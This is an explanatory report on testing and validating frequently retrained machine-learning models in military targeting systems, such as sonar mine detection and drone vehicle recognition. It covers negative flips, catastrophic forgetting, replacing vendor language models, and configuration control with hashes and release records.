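# Validating frequently updated machine learning in safety-critical targeting systems

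## Targeting models and why they are updated

In targeting, an armed force finds possible targets, identifies them and decides whether to attack. Much of the finding and identifying now relies on machine learning, which is software whose behaviour is learned from examples instead of written as rules by a programmer. Mine-hunting submersibles use it to detect mines in sonar images, and drones use it to mark ships on an operator's screen. Engineers update this software often, in some projects within days of finding a fault, but the procedures for testing and approving weapons were developed for equipment that stayed the same for years. Validating a frequently updated system means establishing that each version still does what its users need in the places where they use it.

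### From sensor image to decision

An unmanned underwater vehicle might, for example, search a shipping channel for mines. Its side-scan sonar sends pulses of sound out to either side and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes. A recognition model searches that picture for anything that stands out and draws a box around it (detection). The model then classifies the contents of the box as, say, a mine, rock or lobster pot (classification) and gives a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The software compares that score with a threshold that people chose beforehand. If the score is above the threshold, the contact appears on an operator's display or cues a closer look with a camera. If it is below, the contact is logged at best. The operator decides what happens next, for instance whether to send a diver, lay a charge or route ships around the spot.

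Scores can be read as probabilities only if someone has compared them with what divers found. Without that comparison, a score of 0.9 may not mean that nine in ten such contacts are mines, and a comparison from one sea may not hold in another.

Recognition from the air follows the same steps. *Rapid Retraining Architecture for Deploying AI/ML at the Speed of Relevance* (Chen, Dorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for recognising targets at sea, run at the drone manufacturer General Atomics. An aircraft's sensors feed the model, coloured boxes appear on the operator's screen, and a record of detections and mistakes goes back to the developers. The Pentagon also wants recognition software on remotely operated gun turrets to help crews tell small drones from birds, according to Developments Today's *The Pentagon wants faster decisions against small drones*.

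Decision-support software, used in a headquarters, takes in reports, video and images from many places and helps staff assemble and rank a list of targets. The Pentagon has not said exactly how it used such tools against Iran in 2026, but outside experts interviewed for CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* described software that sifts intelligence, builds target packages and assigns the means of attack. One of them, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery, gave an unofficial figure of roughly a thousand potential targets a day. If that is about right, a new version that got one more entry in a hundred wrong would add about ten bad entries every day. These errors are also harder to count than a recognition model's, because a diver can check whether a box in a sonar image held a mine, but there is no equally clear way to label the correct order of a target list.

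### Two errors and one threshold

A recognition model contains a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To set the weights, a training program runs labelled images through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. Developers then try the trained model on a test set of labelled images that they kept out of training. Its errors on these images are either missed targets, where it produces no alert for a real mine, or false alarms, where it produces an alert for something harmless.

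Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test set holds 1,000 sonar contacts, of which 100 are mines and 900 are rocks and debris. The same model, with the same weights, gives these counts at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Mines flagged | Missed targets | False alarms | Harmless objects correctly ignored | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 180 | 720 | 81.7% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 840 | 93.0% |
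| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 9 | 891 | 96.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 removes 171 false alarms but leaves 27 more mines in the channel. Accuracy alone is a poor guide because most of the contacts are rocks. As the last column shows, accuracy is highest at the setting that misses nearly a third of the mines.

The counts also depend on where the vehicle operates. If it moves to a channel where only 10 of 1,000 contacts are mines, and the threshold stays at 0.5 and the model errs at the same rates as before, it flags 9 mines and 66 harmless objects. Only 12% of alerts are then real, compared with 60% in the test set. An operator who sees about seven false alerts for every real one may well start to dismiss alerts without checking them, even though the software has not changed.

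If a person must start every action, a false alarm mostly takes up time and attention. It is more serious if the machine starts the action and a person has to notice the error and stop it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 but not released to the public, presents human-initiated action as current practice and envisages machine-initiated action for the future. The revision also warns against over-reliance on AI output, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

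### Verification, validation and certification

Engineers and regulators use three assurance terms when discussing such systems. Verification means showing that a system meets its written requirements. If a contract requires finding at least 90 of the 100 mines with no more than 60 false alarms, engineers count both on the test set, and the model above passes at 0.5. Validation means showing that the system does what its users need in real use. In this example, that means showing that crews with this vehicle, in this strait and this weather, actually clear the channel. Machine-learning developers also use the term "validation set" for data used to tune a model, but good results on that data do not show that the system is validated in the engineering sense. Certification is an authority's formal finding that the system meets the rules that apply to it. An approval normally holds for stated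 operating conditions, meaning the sensors, places, weather, targets and countermeasures that the evidence covers.

The US Air Force has long split its testing along similar lines. Developmental testing checks a system against its technical specifications and contract. In operational testing, representative crews use the system under conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage. An aircraft passes one, then the other, and then enters service. In the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023; DAF is the Department of the Air Force), an expert committee found that this sequence had worked well for most weapons for about 70 years but concluded that it fails for AI. The sequence ends when testing and development are complete, but the committee held that AI models need retraining and retesting for as long as they are in use.

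An update is any change to a fielded model's behaviour. It may be a set of retrained weights, a different model, a new threshold (as the table shows), or a new compression of the same weights to fit a smaller computer. Most fielded models are frozen between updates, meaning their weights stay fixed until the developers release a new version. The General Atomics system and the Navy's mine-hunting vehicles both work this way, with developers using data returned from the field to train each new version.

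A model that learns in service changes its own weights as it operates, so ten vehicles that start with identical software may have ten different, untested models a week later. Freezing the weights at least gives testers a fixed model to test. War may still lead forces to use many different versions. The National Academies committee expected that many forward units would lack the bandwidth to send data home and would need people who can retrain and retest models on the spot. Those local versions could be frozen, but there would be more of them, with fewer people and less computing power to check each one.

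### Reasons for replacing a model

Most of the technical reasons are forms of distribution shift, in which the data a model processes in use differ from the data on which its developers trained it. Douglas Beck, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, and Radha Plumb, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described a Navy example in *DIU and CDAO* (2025). When crews moved mine-hunting vehicles to a new locale, the recognition software began to produce false alarms. Alex Campbell of DIU, quoted by Latent AI, a supplier to the project, explained that the sea floor of the Red Sea does not look like the sea floor off Hawaii. Marine life can also cause problems. According to a Navy call for research proposals, Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, developers built the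 existing software for uniform seabeds with little marine life, and it performs worse in coastal waters, where living things clutter the picture.

A change of season can affect a model on land as a change of sea does under water. If a model was trained on images of vehicles in summer fields, the background will be different after snow. A new sensor changes every image, even if the scene stays the same. New target types are a harder problem, since a model has no examples of a mine that its developers have never recorded. Opponents also change their tactics and equipment, sometimes to defeat the software. Some updates repair faults found during use, which is why General Atomics has its system record misclassifications.

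The National Academies committee said that fielded models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. It also pointed out the consequences of a mislabelled object feeding into a targeting decision.

Models are also replaced for reasons unrelated to performance. CBS News reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon, after a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, wanted the company's technology out of military operations within six months. Evidence about the old model does not automatically apply to its replacement.

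### How quickly new versions arrive

Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), the Navy's work with DIU on the mine-hunting vehicles, is the best-documented case and has run since 2022. Before the project, an update took up to six months, and much of that time seems to have been spent on transport and waiting. Taylor (2024), in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*, reported Beck's account that operators pulled the software out of a Lionfish underwater vehicle and mailed it to engineers, who returned it six months later. Beck and Plumb said that hard drives had to be flown because the department's secure networks were divided. Domino Data Lab, one of five suppliers of the new tools, writes in *Mean time to effect* (2026) that software updates were tied to the vehicles' hardware maintenance.

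AMMO gave the Navy and its contractors common tools for training, tracking and redeploying models. In an exercise in the fall of 2023, crews collected sensor data, developers trained new models on a wider range of threats, and the updated models went back to the operators. According to DIU figures reported by the trade news site ExecutiveBiz, the time for an update fell by 97%. A 97% cut from six months leaves five or six days. That fits the "few days" given by Beck and Plumb and the six days that Domino gave in August 2026, so these may be three reports of one measurement. The starting point is less consistent, as Domino now puts the old retraining cycle at twelve months and the old deployment time at six months.

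The Navy awarded Domino another $16.5 million in 2025 for work that extended beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). A contract worth up to $99.7 million followed in April 2026, while the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief operating officer told Reuters that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week, a process that would once have taken a year, according to Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (2026). A Navy spokesman had no immediate comment on the claim.

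All of these figures are cycle times, and all come from the project's sponsors or from a company that sells the tools. The six-day figure shows how fast an update can go through, but not how many the Navy has fielded. None of these accounts includes data on the updated models' missed targets or false alarms. AMMO does provide fairly good evidence that logistics caused much of the old delay. Once hard drives no longer have to be flown, testing takes up a larger share of the remaining time.

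The General Atomics figures need similar care. Chen and colleagues wrote that manual processes often take months or years to turn field reports into a better model and that their automated pipeline takes weeks and days, but they did not measure that interval. Their headline 75% saving is an estimated reduction in an experienced user's hands-on time, from 222 seconds of typing, clicking and checking to 54. The estimate excludes computing, labelling and time spent thinking about the results, and the steps listed for the manual and automated processes do not include approval by anyone outside the development team. The model's normalised accuracy improved by roughly 10.6% between October 2022 and May 2023, but the training data grew by about 11% over the same months, so the paper cannot show how much of the gain came from faster retraining.

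American officials often cite Ukraine as the reason to update military technology quickly. In *Prepared Remarks by Douglas A. Beck*, Beck (2024) told a House subcommittee that change there and elsewhere is so fast that the Pentagon must update many capabilities within weeks or even days, or they will become obsolete before production. (The cover is dated 2024, but the text discusses events of 2025.) He was speaking of military technology in general and did not say how often either side retrains a recognition model, so his testimony supports the need for fast updates better than it supports any particular retraining schedule.

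### Old evidence and new versions

A test result describes the version of the model that was tested. If a full operational trial lasts six months and developers release a new model every six days, they will have released about thirty versions by the time the trial report is ready, and no vehicle will still carry the version that the report describes. Testers can shorten the trial and learn less about each version, or they can argue that the new version is similar enough to the old one for the old evidence to count. That argument needs its own evidence, because retraining can change a model's behaviour on images where developers intended no change.

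Holding back an update also carries risk. A model approved on Baltic data may be unchanged, but in the Strait of Hormuz it is working outside the conditions of its approval. It may miss an unfamiliar mine, or raise so many false alarms that the crew stops trusting it. A commander must choose between a known version in untested conditions and a barely tested version trained for those conditions. The safer choice depends on how often each version misses mines and raises false alarms in the new waters.

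The National Academies committee asked for each retrained model to be evaluated under both the previous and the newly observed conditions. Beck and Plumb wrote that they expect suppliers to deliver evaluation data along with their models, so that the department can check for lost abilities. Testing under the previous conditions is easier because labeled images already exist. For the new waters, someone has to collect images and establish what each contact was, and in the first days of a deployment there may be only a handful of confirmed mines on which to compare the old and retrained models.

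## How an update changes behaviour that was already tested

A programmer who fixes a fault in ordinary software edits a few lines and can usually trace which other functions depend on them. A recognition model uses the same weights to score mines, rocks and every other object, and retraining can change any of those weights.

Suppose crews report that a model misses a new cone-shaped mine, and developers retrain it with a few hundred images of the cone. To raise the cone's score, the training program may strengthen weights that respond to short, rounded sonar shadows. Boulders cast similar shadows, so some that used to score below the threshold now score above it. Other adjustments may lower the score of a cylindrical mine that the old version always found. Training minimises average error, so a step that makes the model detect five more cones but miss two more cylinders can count as an improvement.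 *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that this objective does not constrain the result for any particular case, and that an update can also make a model less resistant to manipulated inputs.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) conclude that a safety-critical model needs complete re-evaluation after every update unless a guarantee was established beforehand. They concede that this is often impractical because it costs too much, takes too long or requires data that is no longer available.

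### Negative flips

Engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something the previous version did correctly. To measure regressions, they run both versions on the same labelled test cases and compare the answers case by case. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that are negative flips.

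Cases that both versions get right, or both get wrong, cancel out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. What remains is:

change in accuracy = (corrected cases − negative flips) ÷ all test cases

Suppose the old model makes 500 errors on 10,000 images. The new model corrects 300 of those errors but makes 200 new ones.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right (9,500) | 9,300 | 200 |
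| Old version wrong (500) | 300 | 200 |

An update can raise a model's accuracy from 95% to 96% even though 2% of the test cases go from right to wrong. In a test of 10,000 cases, the same gain could come from correcting 100 errors and introducing none, or from correcting all 500 and introducing 400 new ones. A buyer cannot tell which happened from the two accuracy figures alone.

The overall figures also don't show where the new errors fall. Suppose 250 of the 10,000 images show ambulances, which the laws of war protect, and the old version recognised 240 of them. If the 200 negative flips are spread evenly over the images, the new version loses about five ambulances. If all 200 are ambulances, and none of the corrected cases is, the new version recognises only 40 of the 250. Accuracy on ambulances then falls from 96% to 16%, while overall accuracy stays at 96%. Because even a low overall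 flip rate can hide a large drop in accuracy on a small class, a release rule needs a separate limit for any class where an error could mean an unlawful attack.

Changing the threshold also causes flips, although these are easier to predict. In the earlier sonar example, when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the system misses 20 mines it previously detected and raises 51 fewer false alarms. This is a net gain of 31 correct cases in 1,000, which increases accuracy from 93.0% to 96.1%. Every negative flip is a missed mine, because a higher threshold can only remove alerts. Retraining can cause flips in either direction and in any class.

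### Catastrophic forgetting

The way to teach a model something new that takes the least computation is fine-tuning, which here means continuing to train the old version on the new images alone. Because the training data contains no old images, training can overwrite weights that the old classes depended on without incurring a penalty. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, an abrupt loss of earlier abilities.

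Fine-tuning an object detector on new categories can erase its ability to detect the old ones. Researchers usually score detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed objects and false detections. In *Focus, Align, and Sustain* (2026), plain fine-tuning on new categories lowered a detector's score on the old categories from 48 to 0. *CL3DOD* (2026) reports the same result for outdoor 3D object detectors, whose scores on all six earlier classes had fallen to zero after the third round of training. Freezing the old model and adding new classes to it largely preserved the old abilities, but this method scored only 22 on the second round's classes, and in one experiment it never learned to detect trucks.

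An update can also make a detector forget some classes more than others. *STAR-IOD* (2026) tested a detector for aerial and satellite images with a built-in remedy for forgetting. After an update, its score fell by 19.1% for harbours and 11.5% for bridges, but only 4.4% for motorway service areas and hardly at all for toll stations. Harbours and bridges were among the classes it had handled poorly before the update. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the classes most at risk are those a detector already handles poorly.

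A model can forget even if the list of targets stays the same. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) trained drone detectors on one set of thermal images after another and traced much of the forgetting to changes in how large the drones appeared. A detector retrained on nearby drones may therefore get worse at detecting distant ones, and an overall score for "drone" might not show this.

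Limiting the number of weights that training can change does not reliably contain the damage either. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about medical images. The researchers trained it on one dataset and then on another from a different branch of medicine, using a common method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Performance on the first dataset dropped by more than 50%. With the paper's modified version of this method, it dropped by about 5%.

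Developers can avoid most of this by keeping the old images and retraining on old and new together. The National Academies committee expected forward units to retrain models on the spot. These units would be most at risk, since they may have no copy of the original training set.

### Different results from the same data

Keeping all the old data prevents collapse, but it does not reproduce the old model. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the images in random order, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. The two resulting models tend to make about the same number of errors, but on different images.

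In the standard demonstration, *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon (2020) trained the same small network twice on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, yet going from the first network to the second produced negative flips on 6.44% of the test images. By the formula above, the second network must have corrected the first's errors on 6.39% of the images. The two changes almost cancel, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed them.

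Better models and shared starting points reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early image classifier, with a far more accurate 152-layer network, about 3% of the images still flipped from right to wrong. On a second dataset, they started both versions from the same pretrained weights, and 7.77% of cases flipped. Models tended to be uncertain about the flipped images, but the overlap with other images was too large for uncertainty to identify them.

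D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined how such differences affect a model used outside the conditions of its training data. They attribute the effects to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score alike on held-out test data, much as a set of equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. The data then provide no basis for selecting a model that will also work elsewhere.

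The researchers, most of them at Google, trained models repeatedly while varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements. They confirmed that the models scored alike on ordinary test data and then ran stress tests. Some tests compared performance across subgroups, some used data from changed conditions, and others altered single inputs to see whether the output changed when it should not. The researchers did this for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, and found evidence of underspecification in every application. The models performed differently from one another under stress, rather than simply all getting worse.

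D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a defect built into the data. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training images, so any well-trained model would tend to use them, and testers who find such a defect in one version can expect it in the next. When the problem is underspecification, testers cannot assume that a result for one version will hold for the next. If version 12 of a mine-hunting model works in silty water, version 13 may not, even with the same training images and the same test score, so testers have to repeat the silty-water test on version 13.

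### Compression and new hardware

Quantisation, a common way to compress a model, stores each weight with fewer digits. The rounding shifts the model's scores slightly. With a threshold of 0.5, this makes no difference to a contact scoring 0.95, but one that scored 0.502 may now score 0.498 and disappear from the operator's list. A new processor or software library can have a similar but smaller effect, because it may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

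*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that ran 30 models on 11 datasets through three machine learning frameworks. The experiment found several bugs and more than 100 inconsistencies between frameworks that should have given the same results. This is good evidence that the software underneath a model can change its output, but the number of inconsistencies does not give a flip rate or an estimate of how many targets a compressed model would lose. It makes sense to run the tests on the compressed version, using the computer it will be deployed on.

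### What reduces negative flips, and at what cost

Copying the old model eliminates negative flips (inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong), but it also keeps every old error. The practical remedies keep the new model's outputs close to the old model's on inputs the old model got right.

Yan and colleagues did this with focal distillation, which adds a penalty during training for the distance between the new model's outputs and the old model's. The penalty applies to all training images but is six times as heavy on those that the old model classified correctly. In the experiment with two runs of the same network, negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, and the new model's error rate rose by 0.18 percentage points. The penalty raised the error rate more when the update was a real improvement. Moving to a 50-layer network cut the error from 30.24% to 25.85% without the penalty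 and to 26.32% with it, while the penalty reduced flips from 4.89% to 2.90%.

Ensembles were more effective. An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, which evens out random differences between training runs. When the old and new versions each used 16 networks, flips fell to 1.70% and accuracy improved. However, an ensemble of that size has roughly 16 times as many weights as a single network, which would be hard to fit on a small drone.

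Neither remedy reduced flips much when the update added classes. When Yan and colleagues increased the number of classes from 500 to 1,000, flips occurred on 8.05% of images from the original 500, and focal distillation reduced this only to about 7%. Targeting models are often updated to add new target types, so this is the more relevant case.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied updates that add new classes. Each added class reduces the space between the existing ones. In a small demonstration, adding dogs to a classifier interfered with its recognition of cats, which look similar. A targeting model that learns to recognise a new armoured ambulance may likewise get worse at recognising armoured personnel carriers, and one that learns a new carrier may get worse at recognising ambulances.

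One method gives the new classes an artificial bonus during training and removes it afterwards. Because the old classes get no bonus, the model learns a wider margin for them. To protect performance on the new classes, the method also distils from both the old model and a reference model trained on all the data.

| Experiment on ImageNet | Negative flips | Error rate of the new version | Further cost |
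|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues: same network retrained, no remedy | 6.44% | 30.29% | none |
| The same, with focal distillation | 2.35% | 30.47% | old model needed during training |
| The same, with ensembles for both versions | 1.70% | 25.98% | about 16 times the weights |
| Ricci and colleagues: 500 classes added, no remedy | 9.15% | 32.88% | none |
| The same, with preserved margins (first variant) | 6.09% | 32.76% | an extra reference model and tuning |
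| The same, with preserved margins (second variant) | 6.02% | 34.12% | an extra reference model and tuning |

The first variant is clearly better because it removes a third of the flips without reducing overall accuracy. But six in a hundred images from the old classes still go from right to wrong. The results also come from everyday photographs, and the penalties count a newly misclassified ambulance the same as any other new error unless developers give it extra weight.

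Another approach keeps the old model in service alongside the new one and chooses between their answers case by case. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists several such methods but proposes instead that a single model withhold its answer when the risk of error is too high. In targeting, the contact would then go to a human operator, which is safer than a confident wrong answer if the operator has time to examine it.

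### Replacing a vendor's language model

An updated mine-hunting model usually shares most of its training data, and often its design, with the version it replaces. But when a military customer replaces one company's general-purpose language model with another's, the design, the training data and the response to a given instruction all change at once. The buyer may not have the weights or training data of either model, in which case it cannot apply distillation or preserve margins. It can still ask both models the same questions and compare the answers.

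The US military faced this situation in March 2026, when the Pentagon decided to remove Anthropic's technology. Anthropic's model Claude was then the only large language model operating on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News. A source familiar with the work said Claude's main task was to sift intelligence reports and summarise patterns in them. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran.

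In their commentary *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report that on May 1 the Pentagon increased the number of vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. They argue that the department did not expand its evaluation staff and infrastructure to match. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 already required the adoption of leading models within 30 days of release. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the deadline and called for assurance, but it did not say which office was responsible or direct any money to the work. With eight vendors and a 30-day limit, an evaluation team could easily have several complete replacements to test at once.

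Neither source compares Claude with its successors on military tasks. The closest public measurements compare successive versions of small open-weight models from the same developer. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports tests of five such updates. When Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5, accuracy on 3,000 hard multiple-choice questions rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the new version got wrong 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly.

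Sheng and Lu divide by the cases that the old version got right, which gives a flip rate of 29.3%. Dividing by all 3,000 questions, as in the definition above, gives about 12%. Both figures are high, partly because the old version was right on only about four questions in ten and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. On school-level arithmetic problems, where the old version was right far more often, the same update made only 31 of 1,196 correct answers wrong, or 2.6%. A flip rate from one task is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, and a general benchmark is weak evidence of how a replacement will summarise intelligence reports.

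To account for luck, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each of 2,000 questions ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. About 11% of the questions became reliably better and about 10% reliably worse, with performance falling in physics and rising in law, economics and psychology. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, performance fell in law. The number of Qwen questions that got worse could be due to chance, so the evidence of real losses is stronger for Llama. For the Llama pair, asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes.

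A buyer who uses a model through a vendor's service may also receive an update without asking for one. Cacioli cites the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, whose accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

Even a change to the software around a language model can alter its answers. Many systems search an archive and give the model the passages they find. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced only the search component and examined questions where the new search missed a relevant passage that the old one had found. The model stopped answering correctly on 15% to 21% of these questions, depending on the search software, compared with 1% to 7% in control samples. For most of the other questions with a missed passage, its answer had already been wrong.

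Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign that would identify likely flips in service, so that the system could send those questions back to the old version. No single sign worked across tasks and updates. Only one of three trials that sent a tenth of the questions back produced a clear net gain, because the old version got some questions wrong that the new one had right. Most of the signs require access to a model's internal values, which vendors of closed models do not normally provide. Sending questions back also requires a working old model, which the buyer loses if it is ordered to remove the vendor. Before access ends, the buyer can put its own test questions to the outgoing model and store the answers. Without those answers, it can measure the new model's accuracy but cannot count negative flips.

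## Recording and controlling each version

To count negative flips, testers have to know exactly which two versions they are comparing. Chen and colleagues write that under the old manual process at General Atomics, developers saved test results in their own folders, where the files were easy to delete, and nobody tracked the released weights consistently. A developer who received a report of a missed ship might have had to guess which training run had produced the model on the aircraft.

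Under configuration control, every version gets an identifier, a recorded approval and links to its test evidence. Each part that engineers track separately is called a configuration item. An approved set of items, recorded together, is a baseline against which engineers compare later changes.

### What identifies a version

The baseline has to include the threshold, camera and software libraries as well as the weights, because the same weights can give different detections if any of these changes. It also has to include whatever is needed to explain how the weights were produced.

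| Item | What can go wrong if the record omits it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Two files with the same name may hold different models, and nobody can tell which one a drone carries. |
| Architecture | The weights are a list of numbers without the function that uses them. The file may fail to load, or load into a similar design and give wrong scores. |
| Training data | Developers cannot check whether the model had any examples of a target it missed. |
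| Test data | A rise in accuracy may only reflect an easier test. |
| Labels and labelling rules | If one team labels burnt-out tanks as tanks and the next team ignores them, the score changes even if the model does not. |
| Training code and settings | Developers cannot repeat the training, or change one setting at a time to find the cause of a fault. |
| Random seed | Developers may credit new data for a difference that chance produced. |
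| Preprocessing | The drone may scale or crop images differently from the training program. The model still runs and gives no error message, but it detects less. |
| Threshold | The same weights may miss 10 mines in 100 or 30, as in the earlier sonar example. |
| Compression | The test report may describe the full model while the drone carries a rounded one that loses contacts near the threshold. |
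| Runtime library | A routine library upgrade can shift the scores although nobody has touched the model. |
| Computer hardware | A replacement processor may round differently, or be too slow to process every frame. |
| Sensor firmware | A camera update may change the contrast, and developers then look for the fault in the weights. |

Each version's record needs separate entries for two kinds of test data. The Pentagon's manual for operational testing of AI, DoD (2024), distinguishes test sets that developers and testers share from independent test sets that developers never receive. If a record gives only "test accuracy 95%", a reader cannot tell whether the figure comes from an independent set or from a shared one that developers may have spent months adjusting the model to fit.

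Labelling rules matter most when a model moves between organisations. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, points out in the Naval Postgraduate School paper *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that if two services label data by different conventions, the receiving service has to reformat it before retraining or testing. Reformatting cannot recover a distinction that the first service never labelled, such as whether a tank was intact or wrecked.

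### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short value that identifies a file by its contents rather than its name. A program computes it from the whole file. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is always 64 characters long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A unit that receives a model computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the release record. If they match, the unit has the recorded file, but if they differ, the unit can't tell from the hashes whether one digit changed or the whole model did.

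The program hashes every image and label file in a dataset, then hashes the list of those hashes to get one value for the whole set. Correcting one label creates a new version of the dataset, and comparing the old and new lists shows which file changed.

An attacker who can replace both the model and the hash printed beside it will pass this check. A digital signature makes such a replacement detectable. The approving office signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. The signature doesn't show that the model is safe or accurate. It will still pass every check if the office signed a model trained on poisoned images, or one that works well in the Baltic but may not in the Red Sea, where it is about to go into service.

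In the old General Atomics process, a developer computed the SHA-256 value, typed the deployment settings into a document and sent both to the integration team with three test images. Three images can expose a gross installation error, such as swapped colour channels, but are far too few to reveal a negative flip.

### One update from report to release

Suppose an army's reconnaissance drones carry version 12 of a vehicle-recognition model, and crews notice that it labels a new type of armoured ambulance as a personnel carrier. Correcting the error begins with a problem report containing the images, the time, the drone's serial number and the model version. Engineers then run the images through an archived copy of version 12. If the copy labels the ambulance correctly, the fault probably lies in the camera, the preprocessing or the installation, and retraining would not fix it.

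Here the copy makes the same mistake, so the engineers write a change request to add one class and leave the threshold alone. They then carry out a change impact analysis, listing every requirement, test and hazard that the change affects. Personnel carriers and ordinary ambulances come first on the list because they look most like the new class. The operator's display also needs a new symbol, and any headquarters software built for twelve classes has to accept thirteen.

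Developers build version 13 from controlled copies of the code and data, compress it and hash the result. Testers outside the development team run both versions on the drone's own computer with the independent test set. The evidence then goes to a configuration control board, which normally includes representatives of engineering, testing, safety and the users. The board can approve the version, refuse it, ask for more tests or limit where crews may use it. Its approval applies only to the file with that hash, so if a developer later rebuilds the file, even for a trivial fix, the new file is not approved.

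Once approved, version 13 and its associated items become the new baseline. Version 12 stays in the archive in case units have to return to it. A release record then lists which drones received the new version and when. With invented values, the complete record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 13, replacing 12 |
| Reason | Problem report 214: armoured ambulance labelled as personnel carrier |
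| Change | One class added; model retrained on old and new images together |
| Architecture | Same network, with 13 outputs in place of 12 |
| Weights | 8-bit compressed file, SHA-256 beginning 7c1e; made from full-precision file beginning 52f0 |
| Training data | Dataset 31: 84,000 old images and 2,600 new ones, SHA-256 beginning e83b |
| Labelling rule | Rule book 6: "unclear" if trees hide more than half of the vehicle |
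| Code, settings and seed | Code revision 9d41, settings file 13, seed 4417 |
| Preprocessing | Images resized to 640 × 640 pixels, unchanged |
| Threshold | 0.5; units may choose from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Library, computer, camera | Runtime 3.2, flight computer B, camera firmware 5.1 |
| Old classes, 8,000 independent test images | 7,520 right before, 7,600 after; 150 corrected, 70 negative flips |
| Ordinary ambulances, 300 of those images | 2 negative flips; limit 3 |
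| New class, 400 further images | 352 right; at least 340 required |
| Known weaknesses | 31 of the 70 negative flips are personnel carriers; no images with snow |
| Board decision | Approved 14 May for farmland and woodland without snow |
| Release | 25 of 40 drones, serial numbers attached |

Accuracy on the old classes rose from 94% to 95%, and the new version met every limit. A careful board would still ask how the model classified the other 48 armoured ambulances. If it classified most of them as personnel carriers, crews need to know that the original fault is rarer but still present.

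### Cards and bills of materials

The example record identifies a version, and a model card explains that version to users. The card is a short document that gives the model's intended uses, limits and test results under various conditions. A data card does the same for a dataset and covers its sources, collection and labelling. DoD requires both cards in a programme's test strategy. The quality of a card depends on how much its writers know and how candid they are, and Courtney notes that no binding standard sets how cards are structured.

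*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft civilian standard from the US standards institute NIST, requires only enough information to identify the model or dataset and makes details of training and evaluation optional. It defines a model as its architecture and parameters, without later processing steps, which would seem to leave out a threshold that separate software applies to the model's scores. A document could meet this standard without letting a reader predict what a fielded system will flag.

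A bill of materials is an inventory that other software can read. Ordinary software bills list programs and libraries so that an owner can quickly find every product containing a faulty one. As *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) points out, these bills do not capture the datasets, models and repeated retraining of an AI system. The two main formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP, have both added entries for models and datasets, but tool support is still limited. Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026), in *AIGen*, found few tools that could generate AI records complying with SPDX 3.0.

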